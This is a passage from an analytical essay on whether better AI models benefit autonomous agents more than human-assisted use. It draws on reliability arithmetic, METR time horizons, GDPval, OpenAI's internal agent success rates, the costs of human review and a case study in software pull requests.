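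The review also covers a 2023 study of radiologists by Agarwal and colleagues, in which predictions from an AI system did not improve average performance. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own reading. A radiologist and an AI system that look at the same scan rely on many of the same clues, so their agreement is weaker evidence that they are right than agreement between two people who have examined different information. Errors of this kind will not disappear just because the AI gets better.

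### Saving time instead of improving the work

People may also choose not to turn a better tool into better work. Chen, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *Better Technology, Worse Motivation*, asked 219 professional and student artists to make two illustrations each, with up to 150 minutes per illustration. Most could use an image generator for the second. The researchers recorded the work on video and had experts rate snapshots taken every 15 minutes.

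Artists reached a quality of 53 out of 100 in 15 minutes with the generator and in an hour without it. But after about an hour, further work with the generator brought hardly any improvement, and many artists stopped. Access to the generator cut the average time by 24 minutes. Final quality rose by only 0.15 standard deviations, which could be chance (p = 0.25), and 36% of the artists who used it produced worse work than before.

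Artists seemed to follow the same rule with and without the generator, and were more likely to stop when the last 15 minutes had brought little improvement. The best illustration in each task won 10,000 yuan, so they had an incentive to continue. The study compares AI with no AI rather than a better model with a worse one, so it is only indirect evidence on model progress. But it suggests that quality may stay flat because people stop once further gains are small, which is a more favourable explanation than that they spoil good work. If the artists valued the time they saved more than a slightly better picture, quality scores understate the generator's value to them.

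This makes little difference to the argument about agents. Amdahl's law limits the gains that people take as saved time, but not gains in quality.

### Where better models did improve assisted work

In some work, assisted quality does rise with better models. A year before his trial with consultants, Merali (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, ran a similar trial with 300 professional translators, who completed 1,800 tasks with one of 13 models or without AI. For each tenfold increase in training compute, translators worked 12.3% faster and their grades rose by 0.18 standard deviations. Less skilled translators gained four times as much as more skilled ones. A good translation may be easier to recognise than a good business report because the translator can compare it with the original sentence by sentence, but the trial did not test this explanation.

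*Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, by Jahani, Suri, Holtz and colleagues, provides clearer evidence from two experiments with image generators. Participants wrote prompts for either OpenAI's DALL-E 2 or its successor, DALL-E 3, without knowing which model they had. In one experiment they tried to reproduce a given picture, and in the other they designed a logo for an imaginary organisation. The analysis covered 3,750 people.

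The better model improved the results in both experiments, by 0.19 standard deviations for copies and 0.57 for logos. The researchers then ran the old prompts through the new model to separate two causes of the improvement:

| Source of the improvement | Copying a picture | Designing a logo |
|---|---|---|
| Same prompts, better model | 51% | 93% |
| Better prompts for the better model | 48% | 7% |

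People using DALL-E 3 wrote prompts about 24% longer than people using DALL-E 2. In the copying task, those prompts accounted for about half the gain. The same prompts did not improve results with DALL-E 2, which could not make use of the detail. In logo design, the contribution of better prompts was small enough to be due to chance.

Automatic prompt rewriting did not replace this adaptation. When GPT-4 silently rewrote the prompts before passing them to DALL-E 3, the benefit of the better model fell by 58% in the copying task, probably because the rewriting added details that weren't in the target picture. The rewriting made no clear difference to the logos.

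These results are probably the best evidence that assistants gain in quality from better models. But Jahani and colleagues measured only one upgrade, between image generators that are now old, and a language model judged the logos. When the researchers asked people to judge a sample, the judges often disagreed with one another. The tasks also made it easy to accept good work. Participants' bonuses depended on their best image, so spoiling a good picture with the next prompt did not reduce their bonus.

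A person can also add something the model lacks. In *Seeking Information with RAG-Assistants* (2026), people answered questions with an assistant that looks up passages in documents before it replies. They were more accurate than the assistant alone at every model size in the study. Some preferred to consult the source document too, which gave them a way to catch the assistant's mistakes without already knowing the answer.

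The evidence therefore suggests that people limit the quality of assisted work only in some situations. Quality tends to rise with better models when people can see whether the output is good or can check it against something, but it tends to stall when they have to judge an answer better than one they could have given themselves. As models improve, more work will fall into the second situation unless ways of checking improve too.

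### Chess

Chess has the longest history of people working with a machine that kept improving. In 1998, a year after losing to IBM's Deep Blue, Garry Kasparov played Veselin Topalov in a match of "advanced chess" in León, Spain, in which each player could consult a computer. The match ended 3–3. Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 a month earlier in rapid games without computers, as he recalled in a 2010 essay for the *New York Review of Books*. The computers did the calculating for both players, which removed much of his advantage.

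In 2005, an online "freestyle" chess tournament let people enter with any combination of players and computers. Two American amateurs using three computers won, ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. Kasparov concluded that a good method of working with computers mattered more than the strength of the player or the computer. Others have cited the result as proof that people and computers together beat computers alone.

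One tournament is weak evidence, however, and it mainly shows that some teams used their computers better than others. To measure the human contribution, a team would have to play many games against the same program running alone on the same hardware.

Chess ratings indirectly measure how hard it has become for a person to improve on a program's play. A player's expected score against an opponent rated d points higher is 1/(1 + 10^(d/400)), so a player rated 400 points lower can expect about 9 points from 100 games. Rating lists now put the best programs well over 400 points above the best people. The two sets of ratings aren't strictly comparable because programs and people seldom play each other, but the programs are clearly stronger. A person who overrides such a program has to find the rare positions in which it is wrong, as the person with the 99% model has to find that model's rare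 errors.

Correspondence chess is a more recent test, because its players may consult programs and have days to think about each move. Nearly all games at the top level now end in draws. If people still added much to their programs, the better players should win more often. But players may still contribute valuable ideas that don't change the results, because chess may be a draw when both sides play well.

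## What an agent gains from the same improvement

An agent works through a task without anyone correcting it, so one mistake can spoil everything that follows. Suppose a task has 100 steps, each step succeeds or fails independently, and any mistake ruins the result. An agent that gets each step right with probability q completes the task with probability q^100.

| Success per step | Expected mistakes in 100 steps | Chance of completing 100 steps | Length of task it completes half the time |
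|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 0.003% | 7 steps |
| 95% | 5 | 0.6% | 14 steps |
| 99% | 1 | 37% | 69 steps |
| 99.5% | 0.5 | 61% | 138 steps |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 90% | 693 steps |

Raising success per step from 99% to 99.5% lifts the agent's chance of completing the task from 37% to 61%. Raising it from 90% to 95% also halves the mistakes, but the agent still fails more than 99 times in 100.

Someone who uses an assistant for the same task fixes mistakes as they go, so their gain depends on how many mistakes the improvement removes. If they catch every mistake and need two minutes to fix each one, the improvement from 90% to 95% saves them ten minutes, and the improvement from 99% to 99.5% saves them one. The agent is still useless on this task after the first improvement and gains more from the second, when the assistant has little left to gain.

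Halving the rate of mistakes raises the chance of completing a task to roughly its square root, for example from 1% to 10% or from 25% to 50%. The gain is largest for tasks the agent previously completed a quarter of the time, and which tasks those are depends on the model. Raising the success rate per step from 90% to 95% barely helps with a 100-step task, but it lifts the agent's chance of completing a ten-step task from 35% to 60%. So agents gain something from every improvement, and how much depends on the amount of valuable work in tasks of the length they have just become able to complete.

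Real agents do better than this simple model when they notice and fix their own mistakes. An agent that errs in 1% of steps but repairs half of its errors does as well as one that errs in 0.5% and repairs none. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) attributes newer models' ability to complete longer tasks mainly to greater reliability and better logical reasoning, tool use and adaptation to mistakes.

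Agents do worse than the model if one mistake leads to another. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) cites experiments in which early errors made later ones more likely when models answered without reasoning first. When Qwen3 reasoned first, it stayed fairly accurate up to its hundredth turn. Asking a model to reconsider doesn't reliably help, because it may change a right answer to a wrong one.

### When an unsupervised attempt is worth making

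Whether an agent is reliable enough depends on what a failure costs. Let p be its reliability, V the worth of a correct result, L the loss from a wrong one, and C the cost of the attempt itself. On average,

value of one attempt = p × V − (1 − p) × L − C

Setting this to zero gives the reliability at which the attempt breaks even:

break-even reliability = (L + C) / (V + L)

The table uses invented prices again, with a correct result worth $100 and an attempt costing $5.

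| Loss from a wrong result | Break-even reliability | Success per step needed on a 100-step task |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | 5% | 97.0% |
| $25 | 24% | 98.6% |
| $400 | 81% | 99.8% |
| $2,000 | 95% | 99.95% |

If a wrong result costs $25, an agent that succeeds one time in four is worth using. If it costs $400, the agent has to succeed four times in five to be worth using. On a 100-step task, that means making about one mistake in 475 steps instead of one in 70.

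The same improvement can therefore be worth a lot or nothing, depending on what a wrong result costs. If a wrong result costs $25, raising reliability from 99% to 99.5% per step increases the value of an attempt from $16 to $46. If a wrong result costs $400, an attempt loses $222 on average before the improvement and $102 after it, so nobody would use either version. The next improvement, to 99.9%, makes an attempt worth $47, and that whole gain comes from the last improvement.

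If an assistant can do the task too, an agent has to at least match the assistant, not just break even. In the example of the family trip, a failed booking cost $60, which was the $40 the trip was worth plus another $20. With $3 of computing and human time per attempt, the agent broke even at a reliability of 38%. But it needed 83% to match the assistant, and 87.5% once the better model had improved the assistant too. Better models thus bring agents closer to being preferred over assistants, even though they also slightly raise the reliability that agents need.

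A person who reviews the result can reduce L by catching errors before they do harm, but the review takes human time. Software can sometimes check the result at almost no cost, for example by running a program's tests. L is then close to zero, and the agent can try again until it succeeds, which takes 1/p attempts on average. At $5 per attempt, the agent with 99% success per step costs about $14 per completed task, and the one with 99.5% costs about $8.

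### METR's time horizons

The best-known measurements of how reliability changes with task length come from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. It pays skilled people to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times them. Agents then attempt the same tasks. As described in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR fits a curve to each agent's results to find the task length, in human working time, at which the agent would succeed half the time. This length is the agent's 50% time horizon. An agent with a two-hour horizon may take much less than two hours to do a task of that length.

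METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons in January with a larger set of 228 tasks:

| Model | 50% time horizon (minutes) | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 3.5 | 1.6–6.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 | 32–106 |
| o3 | 121 | 74–201 |
| GPT-5 | 214 | 117–480 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 320 | 170–729 |

The horizon, the length of task an agent completes half the time, had doubled every 89 days since the start of 2024, compared with every 196 days since 2019. (In March, METR corrected a mistake in its calculations, which changed the estimates somewhat.) In the simple model of independent steps, the horizon doubles when the agent's rate of mistakes halves, so a doubling every 89 days would mean that agents halved their fatal mistakes per hour of work about every three months. Nobody has reported a similar rate of improvement for people who use assistants.

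Horizons are much shorter at 80% success than at 50%. On METR's earlier set of tasks, GPT-5's horizon was 25 minutes at 80% and 2 hours 17 minutes at 50%, according to figures relayed in an online forum post, *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). METR's charts show the 80% horizon growing at a similar rate, from a few seconds in early 2020 to about four hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026.

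*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) draws attention to the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons, and its title suggests an analogy with radioactive decay. If an agent had the same chance of a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, its success rate would halve each time the task grew by a fixed length. The 80% horizon would then be 32% of the 50% horizon, because 0.5^0.32 is 0.8. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came close to this, at 36%, with horizons of 20 and 55 minutes. GPT-5's 80% horizon was only 18% of its 50% horizon, although its figures date from before the March correction.

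METR doesn't report 99% horizons, because measuring them would take a great many very short tasks. If an agent's risk of failure were constant throughout a task, its 99% horizon would be about 1.4% of its 50% horizon. An agent that completed half of all twelve-hour tasks could then reach 99% reliability only on tasks of about ten minutes. The 50% horizon is therefore of very little use to a buyer when errors are expensive.

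An agent with a 50% success rate may still be reliable on some tasks. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that a GPT-5 agent succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying doesn't help with the tasks it always fails. But a user who learns which tasks it always completes can hand over only those, and each attempt is then worth $95 at the prices above, however expensive a failure would be. If the user can't tell the tasks apart and a wrong result costs $400, the average attempt loses $155. People who know an agent's strengths may therefore gain from it long before its average reliability reaches the break-even point.

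### Why the horizons became hard to measure

By early 2026 the best agents could complete nearly all of METR's tasks, which made it difficult to say how long a task they could manage. METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) quotes METR's David Rein as saying, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Ajeya Cotra, also of METR, wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that she didn't take the 12 hours literally. In January she had forecast that the best agents' time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, and she already thought this much too conservative. In May, METR warned that it considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable.

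The data on how long the tasks take people is weak too. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) point out in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that 29% of tasks in the whole set lack a valid human time.

The statisticians Nguyen and Fithian re-analysed METR's results for 26 AI systems. Tasks that take people longer are generally harder for AI, but they found hardly any difference in difficulty between two-minute and half-hour tasks. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Much of the increase from GPT-4's horizon to Claude 3.7 Sonnet's falls in this easier range, so it probably reflects less progress than its size suggests. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have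 grown exponentially.

METR has since added much longer tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published in November, gives the new results. The best models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and this length has been doubling about every 3.6 months, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites the news site The Information.

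Results on work that requires judgment were much worse. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the tests useful. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Software can check code and mathematics, so developers can train models on them by reinforcement learning. They can't easily do this for a task such as choosing a research direction, because it may take months to find out whether the choice was good.

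Very few of the tasks in METR's main set punish errors, according to a passage quoted in *Against the METR graph*, Witkin's critique of the whole approach. This is another difference from most jobs, and it affects the break-even calculation because the horizons measure how often agents succeed where L is small. They can't show whether an agent would work more carefully if it knew a mistake would have serious consequences, or whether the people in charge of it would want to test this.

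### Thousands of tasks rated by workers

In a study of ordinary office work, success falls much more slowly as tasks get longer. For *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) took tasks from the US Department of Labor's catalogue of what people do in each occupation, choosing those where a language model might save at least 10% of the time. GPT-5 wrote realistic examples of each task, and 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025 produced written answers. People with at least six months' experience in the occupation rated the answers from 1 to 9, without knowing that AI had written them. The results so far cover 6,648 tasks and more than 60,000 ratings.

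A rating of 7 or higher meant that a manager would accept the answer without edits. Sixty percent of the answers met this standard, about half were at least as good as an average worker's, and 27% were better.

Success rates were only about 6.6 percentage points lower for tasks ten times as long. The fitted curve gives 63% for tasks that take a person an hour and 57% for tasks that take ten hours. If a ten-hour task were a chain of ten one-hour tasks that all had to succeed, the rate would drop from 63% to 1%. Mertens and colleagues applied the same method to METR's original data and found that success fell four times as steeply with task length.

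Mertens and colleagues checked several explanations for the difference. Leaving out METR's shortest tasks changed little. Workers may have misjudged how long tasks take, which would flatten the curve, but their estimates would have to be off by a factor of more than five to explain the difference. Mertens and colleagues think the kind of work matters more. In their mathematical account, an answer fails when the model makes a fatal mistake in a chain of steps that depend on each other, and the curve is steep only if longer tasks have longer chains. Debugging a large program is such a task, but a longer report may just have more sections, and a weak section needn't spoil the rest.

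As models improved, their success rates rose by about the same amount at every task length, 8 to 10 percentage points a year. On tasks of about an hour and a half, the best models' success rate rose from 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to over 70% in the third quarter of 2025.

This progress looks much larger when measured as a time horizon. The length of task that models completed at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months, a shorter doubling time than METR's. But success falls so slowly as tasks get longer that a small rise in success corresponds to a huge increase in length. A year of doublings at that pace would raise success on a task from 50% to only 59%, compared with 81% on the slope that Mertens and colleagues estimated from METR's data. For this reason, they prefer to measure progress by success rates. Success rates are also the better measure for comparing agents with assistants,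 since a buyer pays for finished tasks.

At these success rates, the agent in the invented example is worth using on tasks of almost any length if a wrong result costs $25, but on almost none if it costs $400. Tasks that the best models completed 80% of the time never took people more than about five minutes. Mertens and colleagues project success rates of 88% to 97% on most such tasks by 2030 if progress continues at its recent pace. Many high-stakes tasks would then reach the point where an agent is worth using within a few years of each other. The researchers regard the projection as an upper bound, since developers may not be able to keep increasing computing power as fast as they have.

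The study is weaker evidence about agents than its size suggests. The models wrote one answer of at most 700 words, with all the necessary information in the question and no files or software to use. They had few opportunities to go wrong halfway through, which may partly explain why long tasks were hardly harder than short ones. Survey raters may also miss errors that would show up once somebody acted on the answer.

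### Agents at work

Companies have begun to publish how agents do on the work that their own staff give them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often coding agents completed research tasks at the company without help:

| Human time the task would take | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

If a correct result is worth $100, a wrong one costs $25 and an attempt costs $5, agents lost an average of $1.25 per attempt on the shorter tasks in March and gained $27.50 in October. On the longer tasks, they went from losing $13.75 per attempt to gaining $13.75. OpenAI's researchers can tell which tasks suit an agent, so they may have made money on some of them all along. If a wrong result cost $400, agents would still have been far from breaking even on either kind of task in October.

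Success rates varied widely around these averages, depending on the kind of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time when they monitored the training of a model, 35% when they launched it, and 25% when they wrote code for running finished models. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report on the figures, adds 72% for answering technical questions and 29% for building the environments in which models train. It also reports OpenAI's warning that the rates depend on more than model quality, because researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over as the models improved. The real improvement was larger than the table shows if researchers moved on to harder tasks, and smaller if they learned to avoid handing over tasks they expected agents to fail.

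In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Naam uses data from OpenAI and Google to argue that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what agents can do. He calculates that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google. The OpenAI figure already allows for vague or unsolvable requests. Estimates extrapolated from METR's data would be 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

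Part of this gap comes from how task length is measured. METR's human times come from people who are new to the project, while the staff of an AI company know their own code. Naam mentions estimates that an expert may be up to ten times faster. Even if that applied in full, agents would still manage only a quarter to a third of the length that the benchmark trend implies. Naam also finds that the 80% horizon at OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October than the trend predicted. This is harder to explain by the difference in measurement, because a constant factor wouldn't affect growth. Four months is a short period, though, and the finding doesn't contradict the large gains in OpenAI's own table, which are for longer tasks at lower success rates.

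Results are similar for office work outside the AI companies' research teams. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on everyday tasks from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. None of them met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two with the highest scores on its general index of capabilities. An employer could still use such work from an assistant as a draft for somebody to finish, but the same work from an agent counts as a failure.

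### Running many agents at once

A company can run a thousand copies of an agent, which multiplies the profit or loss from a single attempt by a thousand. On the shorter research tasks, a thousand attempts at the invented prices would have lost $1,250 in March and earned $27,500 in October. A company has no reason to run agents below break-even, so being able to copy them adds value only once an attempt makes a profit.

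According to the Russian report, the agent work done per OpenAI researcher rose from 0.5 to 5.7 eight-hour days per day. Results may not have grown in proportion, because many attempts fail and some successful ones are on tasks that nobody would have bothered with before. But the researchers clearly value the agents. When asked what they would give up to keep them for three months, 101 staff gave median answers of 30% of their team's computing power and, in a separate question, 40% of its members. The questions were hypothetical, though, and the respondents build such agents for a living.

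Copies help most when the work divides into independent pieces. METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people or agents could do them side by side. METR contrasts them with debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already failed. More copies could search for the next fix in parallel, but the fixes would still have to come one after another.

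There also has to be enough work worth doing. A company will give its agents the most valuable tasks first, so each additional agent gets a less valuable one, and the break-even reliability rises:

| Worth of a correct result | Break-even reliability at $5 per attempt | Break-even reliability at $20 per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | 24% | 36% |
| $50 | 40% | 60% |
| $20 | 67% | 100% |

In these examples, a wrong result costs $25. An agent that succeeds half the time should take on the $50 tasks if each attempt costs $5, but not if it costs $20. Attempts could become that expensive if many companies competed for a limited supply of chips. With a better model, agents earn more on the tasks they already do, and lower-value tasks become worth attempting. Assistants gain much less from the lower-value tasks, because a $20 task may not be worth the minutes a person spends reading the answer.

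### Why faster models don't make agents equally faster

METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, largely because they take fewer actions. They often write a program in one go and have less to look up. But a faster model doesn't shorten the time a coding agent spends waiting for other software to compile a program, run tests or fetch a file, so Amdahl's law limits the overall speedup.

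*AI 50x Faster, Bottlenecked by Human Tools*, an AI-written summary and therefore a poor source, attributes to Google's chief scientist Jeff Dean the view that even infinitely fast models would make agents only two to three times as productive. If that is right, Amdahl's law implies that tools take up between a third and a half of an agent's time today. If they took 30%, a model that ran three and a half times as fast would halve the total time, and the agent would spend 60% of the remaining time waiting for its tools.

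That would be a tighter limit than the consultant's factor of four, but engineers can raise it by speeding up the tools. Examples in the summary include compilers and other programs that developers have rewritten in faster languages, and containers (isolated computing environments) that stay open for days so agents don't have to restart them. Until such changes are common, a general capability gain makes agents faster mainly when it reduces the number of steps they need.

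Speed, like the number of agents, has less value below break-even. If an agent gets a task wrong, finishing in five minutes instead of fifty only lets its owner discover the error sooner.

### The price of a completed task

Agents take little human time per task but use a lot of computing. In October, the median OpenAI researcher's agent use was worth $2,400 a day at the company's customer prices, 62% more than in September. For the heaviest tenth of users, it was at least $23,000 a day. If the median researcher's agents did 5.7 eight-hour days of work each day, an hour of an agent's time cost about $53. That is cheap for an hour of a skilled engineer's work, but the agent may produce nothing in that hour.

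The price of a completed task also depends on reliability. When agents' success rate on four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13% to 35%, the average number of attempts needed for each success fell from 7.7 to 2.9. If an attempt cost the same in both months, the computing cost of a success fell by 63%. But newer models often get better results by working longer on each attempt, in which case the cost of a success falls by less or even rises. An assistant's user also pays for computing, but usually for much less of it per task, because the user does some of the work.

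METR has tried to measure directly when agents become more expensive than people. It compares how much an agent and a person would have to spend to achieve the same result. The "expenditure horizon" is the amount up to which the agent is cheaper. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the first test, which used a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Contributors had already cut the time from 45 minutes to under two minutes. METR estimated that making the training another 1% faster takes a person about 16 hours, including time spent on ideas that fail, and costs about $2,500.

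Six models then tried to improve on a record from March 2026, with a budget of up to $10,000 per run. Their expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. Agents were cheaper than people only for small improvements, if at all, and people were cheaper once the easy ideas had run out. The human cost figure is very uncertain, since METR based it on interviews with two contributors and an AI model's estimates.

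The differences between models fit the break-even calculation. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 produced no results that held up when METR checked them, so the money spent on them was a loss. GPT-5.5 made the training about 1% faster and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, an improvement that would have cost roughly $3,750 in human work. The contest's maintainer thought about 70% of the models' ideas were usable in principle, though many weren't very original.

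## Human checking of agents' work

The agents in the previous section took little human time because the calculations left out the checking or assigned it to software. If a person reviews everything an agent produces, human time becomes a limit again.

Suppose a task takes a person H minutes by hand. An agent does it instead, and the person spends R minutes reviewing the result. They accept a share w of the results and redo the rest by hand. Each task then takes R + (1 − w) × H minutes of their time on average. Dividing the old time by the new time gives

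speed-up = H / (R + (1 − w) × H)

The table applies this to a 60-minute task with a 10-minute review.

| Share of results accepted | Average human time (min) | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64 | 0.9 |
| 50% | 40 | 1.5 |
| 80% | 22 | 2.7 |
| 90% | 16 | 3.8 |
| 100% | 10 | 6 |

The agent saves time only if the person accepts more than one result in six, because each ten-minute review has to save more than ten minutes of work on average. Above that point, each extra ten percentage points save another six minutes per task. The same six minutes are a larger share of a smaller total, so going from 90% to 100% raises the speed-up more than going from 50% to 80%. Once the person accepts every result, the speed-up reaches its limit of H/R, which is 6 here, and a better model helps only if it shortens the review.

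Review time limits the speedup in the same way as the consultant's 15 minutes of judgment. Longer tasks don't raise this limit if review time grows in proportion to the task, as Liang's model predicts. An agent that does a ten-hour task and needs 100 minutes of review still makes the person at most six times as fast.

Agents can escape the limit only if people check less of their work, check it faster or leave the checking to machines.

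### GDPval with and without review

OpenAI has estimated both H and R for professional work. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,320 tasks in 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks, basing them on their own jobs. A task typically requires a finished document, spreadsheet or set of slides. Other experts in the same occupation compared the models' work with a professional's, without being told which was which.

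The researchers estimated times for 220 of the tasks. A professional needed 404 minutes on average to do one by hand, which costs $361 at median wages. Reviewing a model's version took 109 minutes, or $86. The table shows how much faster the professional would be with each model under different assumptions about review.

| Model | Work rated better than the expert's | Speed-up without review | One attempt, then by hand | Repeated attempts |
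|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327 | 0.87 | 0.46 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161 | 1.08 | 1.28 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90 | 1.12 | 1.39 |

GPT-5 is the most useful of the four with review, although without review it looks like the least useful because it takes the longest to answer. Review also reduces the money saved. GPT-5 is 474 times cheaper than the professional without review, 1.18 times cheaper with one attempt and a review, and 1.63 times cheaper with repeated attempts.

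Asking a model to try again saves time under the same condition as asking it once. The share of results that experts accept has to exceed the time spent running the model and reviewing its output, divided by the time the task takes by hand. For GPT-5 this ratio is about 28%, so even if experts accepted everything it produced, the speed-up would be only about 3.6 times. GPT-4o's acceptance rate is far too low to meet the condition, so each further attempt wastes more of the professional's time.

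These estimates probably understate the gains from using the models. Patwardhan and colleagues count a result as accepted only if it beat the expert's, a stricter standard than most employers apply. When other experts re-examined a sample of GPT-5's losing entries, they judged about 71% of them acceptable or even better than the professional's version. If an employer accepted all of those too, the share of accepted results would rise to about 82% and the speed-up from one attempt to about 2.2. The researchers also left out the time that colleagues spend reviewing work done by people, and they expect review to get faster with practice.

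In another respect the estimates are too favorable, since they leave out the cost of catastrophic mistakes. The tasks also came with complete instructions. When the researchers cut the instructions to less than half their length, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out what information it needed.

### When it pays to skip the review

A firm can escape the limit by not reviewing. Reviewing is worth the cost only if

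share of wrong results × loss when one gets through > cost of the review

At the earlier price of 50 cents a minute, a ten-minute review costs $5. If a mistake that gets through costs $25, reviewing saves money only when more than 20% of results are wrong. That threshold falls to 1.25% if a mistake costs $400, and to 0.25% if it costs $2,000. These figures assume that reviewers catch every mistake. If they miss some, the thresholds are higher.

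Each general improvement in capability therefore makes it worthwhile to stop reviewing some tasks, starting with those where mistakes do little harm. The ceiling of 6 no longer applies to these tasks, and agents pull ahead of assistants on them.

The firm compares the cost of review with its own losses, which may be only part of the total. Suppose a mistake costs $2,000, of which customers bear $1,600. If 1% of results are wrong, skipping review costs the firm an average of $4 per task, so it won't spend $5 on review, even though the average loss to everyone is $20 per task.

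By GDPval's figures, skipping the review would save $86 per task. Experts rated about 3% of GPT-5's losing entries, or a little under 2% of all its work, as catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong, such as a false diagnosis. Counting only these cases, skipping the review would lose money if a catastrophe cost more than about $4,700.

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, extend this conflict to the whole economy. They compare two costs for every task:

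cost to automate = difficulty of the task / (computing power × available knowledge)

cost to verify = expert's wage × time until mistakes show / expert's experience

The delay matters because somebody is responsible for a mistake until it comes to light. A programmer learns of some errors within milliseconds, when the program fails to compile (turn into something a computer can run). An investor in young companies may wait years. Firms automate a task when an agent costs less than a person's wage, and they can afford to verify it when verifying costs less than the budget for it. Catalini and colleagues name the four possible combinations:

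| | Verifying is affordable | Verifying is too expensive |
|---|---|---|
| **Agents are cheaper than people** | Safe Industrial Zone | Runaway Risk Zone |
| **People are cheaper than agents** | Human Artisan Zone | Pure Tacit Zone |

More computing power moves tasks from the bottom row to the top but not from the right column to the left, so the number of tasks in the Runaway Risk Zone grows. Firms have reason to deploy agents there because they keep the gains and pass part of the risk on to others. Murray adds in *Seeing real value from AI*, an article from MIT's business school about the model, that competition pushes firms to deploy agents before people have fully checked them.

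Verifying can even become more expensive as agents improve. In the model, people gain experience by doing the work and lose it at a constant rate, so it eventually settles at a level proportional to how much they practise. If agents take over half of the practice and nothing replaces it, experience eventually halves and the cost to verify doubles at the same wage. Murray mentions research that found employment of younger workers fell by about 16% in jobs exposed to AI. That fits the theory, but it doesn't show that experienced checkers have become scarcer.

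Catalini and colleagues propose limiting agent use to keep risk within a fixed amount. The permitted amount of agent work would be inversely proportional to the share that people can't verify. Raising the verifiable share from 80% to 90% would halve the unverifiable share and so allow twice as much agent work.

The model explains the incentives well, but it is weak evidence that human checking will hold back the economy. It contains no measurements, and part of the conclusion follows from a definition. Catalini and colleagues count a check as execution rather than verification once a machine can do it, as when software runs a program's tests, so verification is by definition work that only people can do. They also assume that unverified work adds nothing to output even if it is right, which is implausible for a firm whose agents are right 95% of the time.

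### A company that set out to double its pull requests

Programmers usually submit changes to a shared program as "pull requests", which colleagues review before adding them. Companies record this process, so software is a good place to see what happens when production speeds up but review does not.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The company provided unlimited use of AI coding tools, so its results are probably better than average.

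Pull requests per active developer rose 2.09-fold, from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. To find out how much of this was due to AI, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using an AI tool. They removed trends that affected everyone by comparing these developers with coworkers whose AI use did not change in the same months. Their main estimate is a 1.46-fold increase, made up of an initial jump of about 12% and a larger gain that grew as developers used the tools more.

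Nobody assigned the tools at random, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Two stricter methods put the average effect of adoption at 14% and 18%, and neither is clearly different from zero. He and colleagues couldn't tell whether better models contributed. When they tested their method on an invented August 2025 model release, the estimated effect was as large as for the real releases.

They can say more about where the extra work went. The total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, partly because the company had more developers, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold. That doubled the number of pull requests per reviewer, and the company changed how it reviewed them:

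| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by AI | about 19% | about 84% |
| With a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Approved by a person without comment | about 50% | about 50% |

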